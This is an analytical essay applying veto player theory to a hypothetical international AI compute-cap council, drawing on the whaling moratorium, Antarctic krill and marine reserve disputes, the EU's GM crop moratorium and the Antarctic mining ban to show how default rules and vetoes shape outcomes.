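Ganghof argues that researchers have too much freedom in deciding who the veto holders are and what they want. For example, a British government made significant concessions on pension reform even though its opponents had few formal vetoes. Giuliano Bonoli made the theory fit by dividing the British executive into several veto holders. Ganghof suggests that the government might have made the concessions simply because it better understood what its plan would cost.

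Researchers who test veto player theory statistically can choose among published indices that count from two to ten types of veto holder and rank countries quite differently. A researcher who tries enough of these indices will probably find one that correlates with the outcome of interest.

Preferences are even harder to measure, because people's views on a policy depend on what they think it will do. After the United States cut tax rates in 1986, Mark Hallerberg and Scott Basinger found that countries with a single veto holder made larger cuts than countries with several. Tsebelis noted that left-wing governments in Australia and New Zealand had cut taxes about as much as Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives, and wrote that partisanship did not matter "once they decided to decrease taxes". Ganghof replies that this leaves out why they decided to. He thinks the American reform changed finance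 ministers' beliefs about the effects of high tax rates. If so, parties within each country probably reached similar conclusions, and the number of vetoes would have mattered little. His own research supports this. Australia also had a second veto holder, the Senate, whose power to reject tax bills Tsebelis had denied in earlier work.

Ganghof doubts that the labour-law study could have refuted the theory, because researchers could have blamed a contrary result on the crude left-right scores. He therefore prefers to call the theory a framework, which yields testable predictions only when researchers add assumptions about what veto holders want. König and Troeger's budget study partly answers this objection because it measures positions on each budget item. The constitutional study avoids the problem by leaving preferences out, but as a result it cannot show whether distance between veto holders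 matters.

### Members that block too much or too little

Tsebelis assumes that a veto holder accepts any proposal it prefers to the status quo. Ganghof and Thomas Bräuninger relax this assumption with a "sacrifice ratio". This is the greatest distance from its ideal point at which a veto holder will accept a new policy, divided by the distance from that ideal point to the status quo. Tsebelis's assumption implies a ratio of 1. An opposition party may have a lower ratio because voters tend to credit the government for new laws. A small coalition partner that wants to stay in office may have a ratio above 1 and accept a policy slightly worse than the status quo.

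The council of three shows how much this can matter.

| Member | Ideal point | Caps it accepts with a ratio of 1 | Caps it accepts with a ratio of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25.2 | 25 to 25.4 | 25.08 to 25.32 |
| B | 26 | 25 to 27 | 25.4 to 26.6 |
| C | 27 | 25 to 29 | 25.8 to 28.2 |

With a ratio of 0.6, no cap is acceptable to all three, so the cap stays at 25 although they all want it higher. C could cause this deadlock alone if its ratio were below 0.8, because even a cap of 25.4 would leave it 1.6 from its ideal, compared with 2 now. C might have a ratio this low if it thought a small increase would mainly benefit a rival, or if its government feared looking weak at home. If A had a ratio of 1.5, it would accept a cap of up to 25.5 to keep the council working.

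Some veto players rarely use their vetoes. For most of the period since 1962, small parties and independents have held the deciding votes in the Australian Senate. They have no realistic chance of forming a government and do not want a reputation for obstruction, so they mostly revise bills instead of blocking them. Norms can also create vetoes. Under the Luxembourg compromise, EU governments kept to unanimity even though their treaties already allowed majority voting. An AI treaty with majority voting could work the same way if its members were unwilling to outvote a major power.

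Tsebelis argues in partial reply that even when a coalition has more parties than it needs, every partner still counts because the others cannot simply ignore its objections. But he accepts that a party does not hold a veto on an issue if it disagrees but will not risk a government crisis over it. This exception is sensible, but it makes prediction harder because observers may not know until the vote whether a party is willing to block.

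### Applying the results to rival powers

Large changes are rare when veto holders disagree about which way to move, and this result seems the most likely to apply to an AI council. The studies of labour laws, budgets and constitutional amendments all support it, though with varying strength. They give much less support to exact figures such as the limit of 25.4, because they mostly compare averages across many governments.

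Rival powers differ from the parties in a cabinet, which usually want their government to survive. The United States and China might behave more like a government and its opposition, with sacrifice ratios below 1. The council would then be more prone to deadlock than the basic theory predicts. But rival powers also negotiate over trade and security, which gives them more room for side deals. Tsebelis leaves such deals out of his theory because they would make almost any outcome acceptable and systematic analysis impossible.

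Scientific uncertainty is a further difficulty, because members who want the same outcome may still disagree about the facts. Suppose A, B and C all want the highest cap that keeps the risk of a catastrophe below the same level, but their scientists estimate that cap at 25.2, 26 and 27. A joint study then estimates it at 26, and each government gives the study as much weight as its own scientists' estimate. A's ideal point rises to 25.6 and C's falls to 26.5, which halves the distance between them. A would now accept a cap of up to 26.2 instead of 25.4, which allows over six times as much compute, although the same three members hold vetoes. If the study's estimate had been 24, the ideal points would be 24.6, 25 and 25.5, and the cap would stay at 25.

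However, the governments might not give the study equal weight. Ganghof draws on psychological research showing that people tend to interpret evidence as supporting conclusions they already favour. He suggests that parties that govern together may come to agree more, while opposition parties try to set themselves apart. On an AI council, a state whose companies were ahead might dismiss a warning that convinced a state whose companies were behind.

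An independent scientific panel might take a position outside the range of positions held by the governments that appointed it. Ganghof gives the example of German tax law, where politicians and constitutional judges both accept that the state should tax different kinds of income equally. Politicians weigh this principle against revenue, efficiency and votes, while judges need a ruling they can defend in law. The court's position can therefore lie outside the parties' range, which makes it an important veto holder. A scientific panel might similarly approve only caps that it could defend with published evidence. If the highest such cap were 24.8 and the treaty required the panel's consent, the council could not raise the cap from 25 even if all three governments wanted to.

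## Moratoria that needed a vote to lift or renew

The statistical studies deal mostly with parliaments and cabinets. A compute cap more closely resembles a treaty that bans or limits an activity until its members vote otherwise, and the stalled talks on seabed mining are one example. Four others have longer voting records or more precise rules: commercial whaling, fishing and marine reserves around Antarctica, genetically modified crops in the European Union, and mining in Antarctica.

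### Commercial whaling

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) sets catch limits in the Schedule, an annex to its 1946 convention. Each member has one vote, and changing the Schedule requires a three-quarters majority of the members voting, according to the convention's text in Overheid.nl's *Verdrag tot regeling van de walvisvangst* (1946).

In July 1982 the International Whaling Commission (IWC) voted by 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season. The proposal needed three-quarters of the votes cast, excluding abstentions, which was 24 of 32, so it would have failed if two of its supporters had voted against it. The new rule, paragraph 10(e) in the IWC's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention*, committed members to assess its effects by 1990 and consider other limits. The zero limits would stay in force if members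 failed to agree, and supporters of whaling now needed three votes for every vote against them to change the limits.

The IWC's Scientific Committee did its part of the review by developing the Revised Management Procedure, a formula that calculates a catch limit from past catches and estimates of a whale population. The limit is zero for any population below 54% of its pre-hunting size. When the IWC declined to adopt the formula in 1993, the committee's chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned. The IWC accepted it the next year but would not use it without a system of inspection and observation. Members negotiated over that system until 2006 and then gave up, so the IWC has never used the formula to set a commercial catch limit.

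In 2006, pro-whaling states won a declaration, by 33 votes to 32, that the moratorium was no longer necessary. The declaration needed only a simple majority and had no effect on catch limits, which were still zero after the 2014 meeting, according to the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* (2014). In 2018, Japan proposed catch limits for some of the more abundant species and lost by 41 votes to 27. At the same meeting, members voted 39 to 25 for a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic, which also fell short of the required three-quarters majority. The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention* lists both proposals as not adopted. The three-quarters threshold therefore protected the existing rules against both camps.

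The moratorium did not stop all commercial whaling, because a member can opt out of a change by objecting within 90 days. The notes in the International Whaling Commission's *1946 Whaling Convention Schedule* (2019) list objections to the zero limits from Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union. Norway kept its objection and has hunted commercially since 1993. Iceland had not objected in time, so it left the IWC in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation against paragraph 10(e). On a council of three with this rule, C could have stayed a member and ignored the cap.

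Japan withdrew its objection to the whaling moratorium in the late 1980s after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds. It then hunted under scientific research permits, which the whaling convention lets each government issue for itself. After losing a 2018 vote on resuming commercial whaling, Japan gave notice that it would leave the International Whaling Commission. It left on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial hunting in its own waters the next day.

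Japan did not expand its whaling after withdrawing. It stopped hunting in the Antarctic and set a quota of 383 whales for 2020, whereas its research programmes had been killing about 600 a year. Japanese people ate more than 200,000 tonnes of whale meat a year in the early 1960s, but only a few thousand by the 2010s.

Weak demand is also the main rival explanation for the moratorium's survival. Few governments had a whaling industry left to protect, and many had voters who thought killing any whales was wrong. American pressure kept Japan compliant for years. The voting rule probably mattered most around 2006, when the two sides were almost equal and a simple majority might have restored some hunting. That is uncertain, since some governments may have supported the declaration only because it had no legal effect.

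### Krill and marine reserves around Antarctica

The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR) regulates fishing in the Southern Ocean. Its 27 members (26 states and the European Union) decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Three of its recent disputes have involved the same members and voting rule but differed in what happens when the members fail to agree.

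The first dispute is over marine reserves. Heath (2026), in *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica*, reports that the members committed to a network of protected areas in 2009 but have created only two. One is near the South Orkney Islands and the other is in the Ross Sea. Without a decision, a proposed area stays unprotected.

The second concerns the total catch of krill, the small crustaceans that whales, penguins and seals eat. Conservation Measure 51-01 requires fishing in the main krill area to stop each season when the catch reaches 620,000 tonnes, the "trigger level". This limit stays in place until the members agree how to divide a larger catch among smaller areas. It is about 11% of the measure's long-term catch limit and less than 1% of the estimated krill in the area, according to The Fish Site (2026), a trade publication.

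The third concerns where vessels catch the krill. CCAMLR's *Conservation Measure 51-07 (2021)* (2021) capped the catch from Subarea 48.1, around the Antarctic Peninsula, at 155,000 tonnes, or 25% of the trigger level. The cap was meant to protect predators that breed on land and cannot follow the krill elsewhere. The measure would expire unless the members agreed to update or replace it. CCAMLR's *Conservation Measure 51-07 (2023)* (2023) shows that they renewed it six times after 2009, the last three times for only a year.

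At the October 2024 meeting, most members favoured a package that would keep 51-07 for another year and then start a three-year trial with higher krill limits, but only if members agreed on a reserve around the Peninsula. China objected to tying the krill rules to a reserve, and Russia thought the plan premature and scientifically unjustified. When the package failed, the chair proposed keeping 51-07 for a year on its own. Members reached no consensus on that either (CCAMLR, 2024), and the measure expired.

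Accounts differ on who blocked the renewal. Mongabay's *More krill fishing and no new protected areas for Antarctic seas* (2024) names China and Russia. An interview in Polar Journal names only China, and the United States and Australia later blamed "one Member". China replied that no delegation had asked for the measure to expire and that the measure's own text provided for its expiry. That is accurate, but a member can end a measure that expires by default by blocking its renewal.

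The effect on fishing was quick. In the 2024/25 season, the catch reached the trigger level for the first time and exceeded it by 4,917 tonnes, with about 58% of the catch from Subarea 48.1, according to CCAMLR's *Report of the Forty-fourth Meeting of the Commission* (2025). The subarea's catch, about 362,000 tonnes, was more than twice what 51-07 would have allowed and more than twice the previous season's. The fishery closed on 1 August 2025, about four months early.

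CCAMLR's Scientific Committee concluded that catches this high around the Peninsula could not have happened under 51-07. It also thought that sea ice and the patchy distribution of krill might have influenced where vessels went. The lapse explains the location of the catch better than its size. The shares in 51-07 added up to 130%, so the fleet could have caught 620,000 tonnes without breaking it. The total catch had already reached a record of about 498,000 tonnes before the measure expired.

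Voluntary restraint only partly replaced the measure. In 2024 China argued that krill companies would still observe their own restricted zones, and it later reported that they had. But some members recalled that the companies' association had also promised to spread the catch as 51-07 required, and this had not happened. Chile's fleet did leave Subarea 48.1 once the catch there reached the old limit of 155,000 tonnes.

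The earlier council-of-three examples suggested that a lapse should put pressure on those who dislike it most. In 2025 those members did make concessions. Most had wanted a reserve in exchange for higher krill limits, but offered to accept a temporary krill measure without one. Proposals from both sides would have raised the limit for Subarea 48.1, but the two sides still disagreed about closed areas and about raising the trigger level, which Chile refused to accept unless the reserve was in place. Many members would have accepted the return of 51-07, but China said it could not go back to an "outdated path".

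The meeting therefore did not restore what had lapsed, but it did not raise the trigger level either. Australia took some comfort from the unchanged trigger level and said that CCAMLR had resisted pressure to compromise on conservation. The old total still applied, which limited the damage the lapse could do and may have made it easier for conservation-minded states to refuse a deal.

In 2026 the fishery again reached the trigger level and closed on 12 August, according to ORCA's *Antarctic krill fishery closes early for second year running* (2026). The October meeting again produced no krill measure and, for the tenth year in a row, no new reserve. Walters (2026) describes in *China's Antarctic marine protected area has a Soviet name* how China, which had joined Russia in blocking reserves for much of that decade, proposed one of its own. Members agreed to hold another round of talks before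 the 2027 meeting. Eco News' *The Tide Is Turning* (2026), which carries a statement from a campaign for the reserves, describes this as a sign that the deadlock may be ending.

In all three disputes, the result favoured the states that preferred the default. States that wanted more fishing kept the Peninsula unprotected and saw 51-07 lapse, while states that wanted less kept the trigger level. The disputes are not fully comparable, because a large permanent reserve restricts a fishing state more than a one-year extension of an existing rule does. Fishing interests had also grown. China and Norway have supported their krill fleets politically and financially, and one Norwegian company took 52% of the 2025 catch, according to De Augustinis (2026), in *China and Norway push to increase krill harvests around Antarctica*.

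In a fourth CCAMLR dispute, members disagreed about the default, meaning what is allowed when no measure is agreed. In 2021 Russia blocked the catch limit for toothfish around South Georgia, which Britain administers. Britain held that fishing could continue and licensed vessels under its own rules, while the United States considered the catch illegal. CCAMLR notes that fishing went ahead in 2022, 2023 and 2024 with no measure in force. If an AI treaty let a cap lapse without specifying what developers could then do, one member could similarly claim that training was legal while another called it a violation.

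### Genetically modified crops in the European Union

From October 1998 to May 2004 the EU authorised no new genetically modified (GM) crops or foods made from them. It never passed a law imposing this halt, so people call it a de facto moratorium.

In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would try to have new authorisations of GM products suspended until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing them. The EU's fifteen members then had 87 weighted votes between them in the Council. A qualified majority required 62 votes, so 26 could block one.

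| Government | Council votes |
|---|---|
| France | 10 |
| Italy | 10 |
| Greece | 5 |
| Denmark | 3 |
| Luxembourg | 2 |
| Total | 30 |

The five could therefore block any approval by the Council, but this was not legally enough to stop an authorisation. If the Council had not acted within three months, the directive then in force required the European Commission, the EU's executive, to adopt its own proposal. In 1997 the Commission had used this procedure to authorise a GM maize that most governments opposed.

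Although authorisation was the legal reversion point, the Commission stopped pressing applications that far, so in practice the reversion point was no authorisation and the moratorium lasted. Many Europeans distrusted official assurances about food after the BSE ("mad cow disease") crisis, and governments could still ban individual products at home. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003. In 2006 its panel found that a general moratorium had been in effect from June 1999 to at least August 2003, and attributed it to the conduct of both the five governments and the Commission.

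New labelling and tracing rules took effect in April 2004. The Commission then resumed the legal procedure with an application to import Bt11 sweetcorn. A committee of national officials had failed to reach a qualified majority, with 33 votes in favour, 29 against and 25 abstentions. Ministers in the Council also failed to reach a qualified majority for or against, and the Commission authorised the sweetcorn on 19 May 2004.

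This became the usual pattern for imported GM food and animal feed. The Commission acknowledged in 2015 that it had been adopting authorisations without a qualified majority of governments in favour. As many governments as before could block a decision, and in some votes more could, but blocking no longer prevented authorisation.

Cultivation went differently. In 2014, 19 of the EU's 28 governments opposed an application to grow 1507, an insect-resistant maize, while five supported it and four abstained. Because the votes were weighted, the 19 fell short of a qualified majority against it. The Commission could have authorised the maize but did not. The next year the EU let each country ban cultivation on its own territory, and 17 soon did so for all or most of the crops concerned.

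The 62-vote threshold cannot explain these changes, since it applied both during the moratorium and when it ended. The 2004 labelling rules seem to have changed the Commission's behaviour more than that of the five governments, several of which still voted against the sweetcorn. This weakens the rival explanation that the moratorium ended because the rules met the governments' condition. The trade complaint also gave the Commission a reason to act, and an import that consumers could avoid was politically easier to approve than a crop in a neighbour's field.

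GM crops kept spreading elsewhere during the moratorium. Farmers worldwide planted about 28 million hectares in 1998 and 81 million in 2004, mostly in the Americas.

### Mining in Antarctica

The Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty, or Madrid Protocol, bans all mineral activity in Antarctica other than scientific research. Governments signed it in 1991, and it took effect on 14 January 1998. The ban continues indefinitely, but a second procedure for changing it becomes available in 2048, which people often mistake for its expiry date.

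Until 2048, an amendment to the protocol needs the unanimous agreement of the 29 Consultative Parties, the states with voting rights under the Antarctic Treaty. All of them must also ratify it. From 2048, any Consultative Party can call a review conference. The conference can adopt an amendment by a majority of all parties to the protocol, provided that the majority includes at least three-quarters (20) of the 26 states that were Consultative Parties in 1991.

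Ratification is the harder stage, because it requires three-quarters of the current Consultative Parties, including all of the original 26. There are now 29 Consultative Parties, so ratification by the original 26 would already exceed the three-quarters threshold of 22. The 2048 procedure therefore removes the vetoes of the three newer members and leaves 26 in place. An amendment lifting the ban would also have to include a binding system for deciding whether mining was acceptable and on what conditions, which rules out a simple repeal that would leave mining unregulated.

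Along with these vetoes, the protocol has an unusual exit clause. If an amendment has not taken effect within three years of the conference adopting it, any party may give notice and leave two years later. This clause was part of a compromise reached after the United States refused to sign an earlier draft that gave every party a permanent veto. If a conference adopted a mining amendment in 2048 and one of the 26 refused to ratify it, the first withdrawals could take effect in 2053.

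A single original party can therefore keep the ban in force, but its refusal lets others leave. If seven of the original 26 vote against the amendment at the conference, it is not adopted, and the others cannot leave by this route.

An AI treaty could borrow this device. C could leave only after a large majority had backed a specific increase and a holdout had blocked it for several years. A frustrated government could not use the clause alone, and a cautious one would know that blocking a widely supported increase could break up the agreement. The clause would be useless on a two-member council, because no proposal could win a large majority if one member opposed it.

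The ban on Antarctic mining followed a veto. In 1988 the treaty states adopted a convention that would have allowed mining under strict controls. It could not take effect unless the states that claim Antarctic territory ratified it, and in 1989 two of them, Australia and France, refused. The treaty states had earlier agreed to refrain from mining while they negotiated, so the continent stayed closed to mining after the convention failed, and supporters of a complete ban had time to win over the rest.

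Nobody has tested the amendment rules, and the ban's record so far is little evidence of how well they would work. Ice up to several kilometres thick covers almost all of the continent, and companies can find the same minerals more cheaply elsewhere. If that were still true in 2048, the ban might survive even if a simple majority could lift it.

### Defaults, vetoes and scientific agreement

| Decision | Votes needed | If members do not agree | Result so far |
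|---|---|---|---|
| Allow commercial whaling | Three-quarters of votes cast | Zero limits stay | Zero limits stay; a few states hunt outside them |
| Create an Antarctic marine reserve | Consensus of 27 | No reserve | Two reserves since 2009 |
| Raise the krill trigger level | Consensus of 27 | 620,000 tonnes stays | Unchanged |
| Renew krill measure 51-07 | Consensus of 27 | Measure expires | Six renewals, then expiry in 2024 |
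| Authorise a GM product | Qualified majority for or against | Commission may authorise | None from 1998 to 2004; mostly imports since |
| Lift the Antarctic mining ban | All 29 Consultative Parties; from 2048, ratification by all of the original 26 | Ban stays | Untested |

The reversion point, the rule that applies if members reach no decision, is a much better guide to these results than the number of vetoes. No single state can block a decision in the IWC, yet its zero catch limits have stayed in place more than three decades past their 1990 review date. Every CCAMLR member has a veto, and the same 27 vetoes kept one limit on krill fishing in place but ended another.

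Part of this success follows by definition, because the default applies whenever members cannot agree. Predicting whether they will agree still requires knowing how many veto holders there are and how far apart they are. Measure 51-07 had an expiry clause for fifteen years, and the members renewed it each time until 2024. The clause did not change, but the catch approached the trigger level, scientists proposed higher limits, and some states tied those limits to a reserve. An expiring AI cap might likewise be renewed several times while it barely constrained developers, then lapse the first time renewing it would hold them back.

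A better test is whether states follow the legal default when they are deadlocked. They did so for the krill measures. In the EU they did not do so until 2004, and over toothfish they could not agree what the default was. The European Commission decided when to use its powers, and the British administration at South Georgia issued the licences, so each could act without agreement among the voting members. A prediction about an AI cap would therefore need to identify who could start or stop a training run when a vote failed.

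Scientific agreement alone did not settle any of the disputes. The IWC accepted its scientists' formula and still set no commercial limits, partly because some members opposed whaling however many whales there were. In CCAMLR each side could cite scientific advice that supported its position, but neither side's advice overcame a veto. China argued that members should follow the Scientific Committee's 2022 advice, which supported a limit of 668,101 tonnes for Subarea 48.1, more than four times the 155,000 tonnes in 51-07. Most other members replied that this advice assumed vessels would spread out their catch. In 2025 they cited the committee's warning that the trigger level alone was not precautionary because the catch was so concentrated.

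Science had more influence on GM imports, where EU law required a safety assessment before authorisation. A favourable assessment rarely produced a qualified majority, but the Commission could act on it when governments deadlocked. Expert advice thus had the most influence where a body that relied on it decided what happened in a deadlock. An AI council might give its scientific panel more influence by letting the cap move when the panel reported, as Finke proposes, than by asking the panel to persuade every government. The panel's mistakes would then also have more effect.

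These cases cannot show how often moratoria survive. They are well known partly because they lasted a long time or caused bitter disputes, and a ban that members quietly dropped after two years is much less likely to attract attention. The three krill and reserve disputes are also not independent tests, because they come from one organisation, with the same governments and rivalries. The cases can show that a particular arrangement is possible and how it worked, but a claim such as "most moratoria outlast their review dates" would need a list of all comparable moratoria, including forgotten ones.

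### How a compute cap would differ

The clearest difference between the whaling moratorium and a fixed cap on AI training compute is how quickly the effect of the limit changes. Whale populations grow by a few per cent a year, so the effect of a zero catch limit changes little between meetings of the International Whaling Commission, which now take place every two years. With sixfold annual algorithmic progress, the effective compute allowed under a fixed cap would rise 36-fold in that time.

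The EU's halt on GM authorisations lasted about five and a half years. Over the same period, a fixed cap would come to allow about 19,000 times as much effective compute if progress were sixfold a year, or about 420 times as much if it were threefold. If an AI council deadlocked for that long, its limit would end up much looser in effect than it was at the start.

Krill and whales are also worth far less commercially than advanced AI could be. Only about eleven vessels fished for krill in the main area in 2026, according to The Fish Site, and Japan's whalers serve a small market. Even so, a few companies and their governments kept the krill dispute going for years. Advanced AI could affect most industries and the balance of military power, so states would have much more to gain from leaving a pause or blocking its renewal. They might also have more to fear from one another's progress, which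 could make them value the limit more than any government values a krill quota.

Fewer states can train frontier models than can send out a fishing fleet, so compliance is easier to monitor, and an agreement between two or three governments might cover most of the frontier. But such an agreement would leave out states with little stake in the industry, which were important in the whaling vote. Most of the 25 states that voted for zero catch limits in 1982 had little or no whaling industry, so they gave up almost nothing by supporting a ban. The two-member council in MIRI's draft treaty would be like a whaling commission made up of only Japan and Norway, which would have imposed a moratorium only if both had come to fear whaling themselves.
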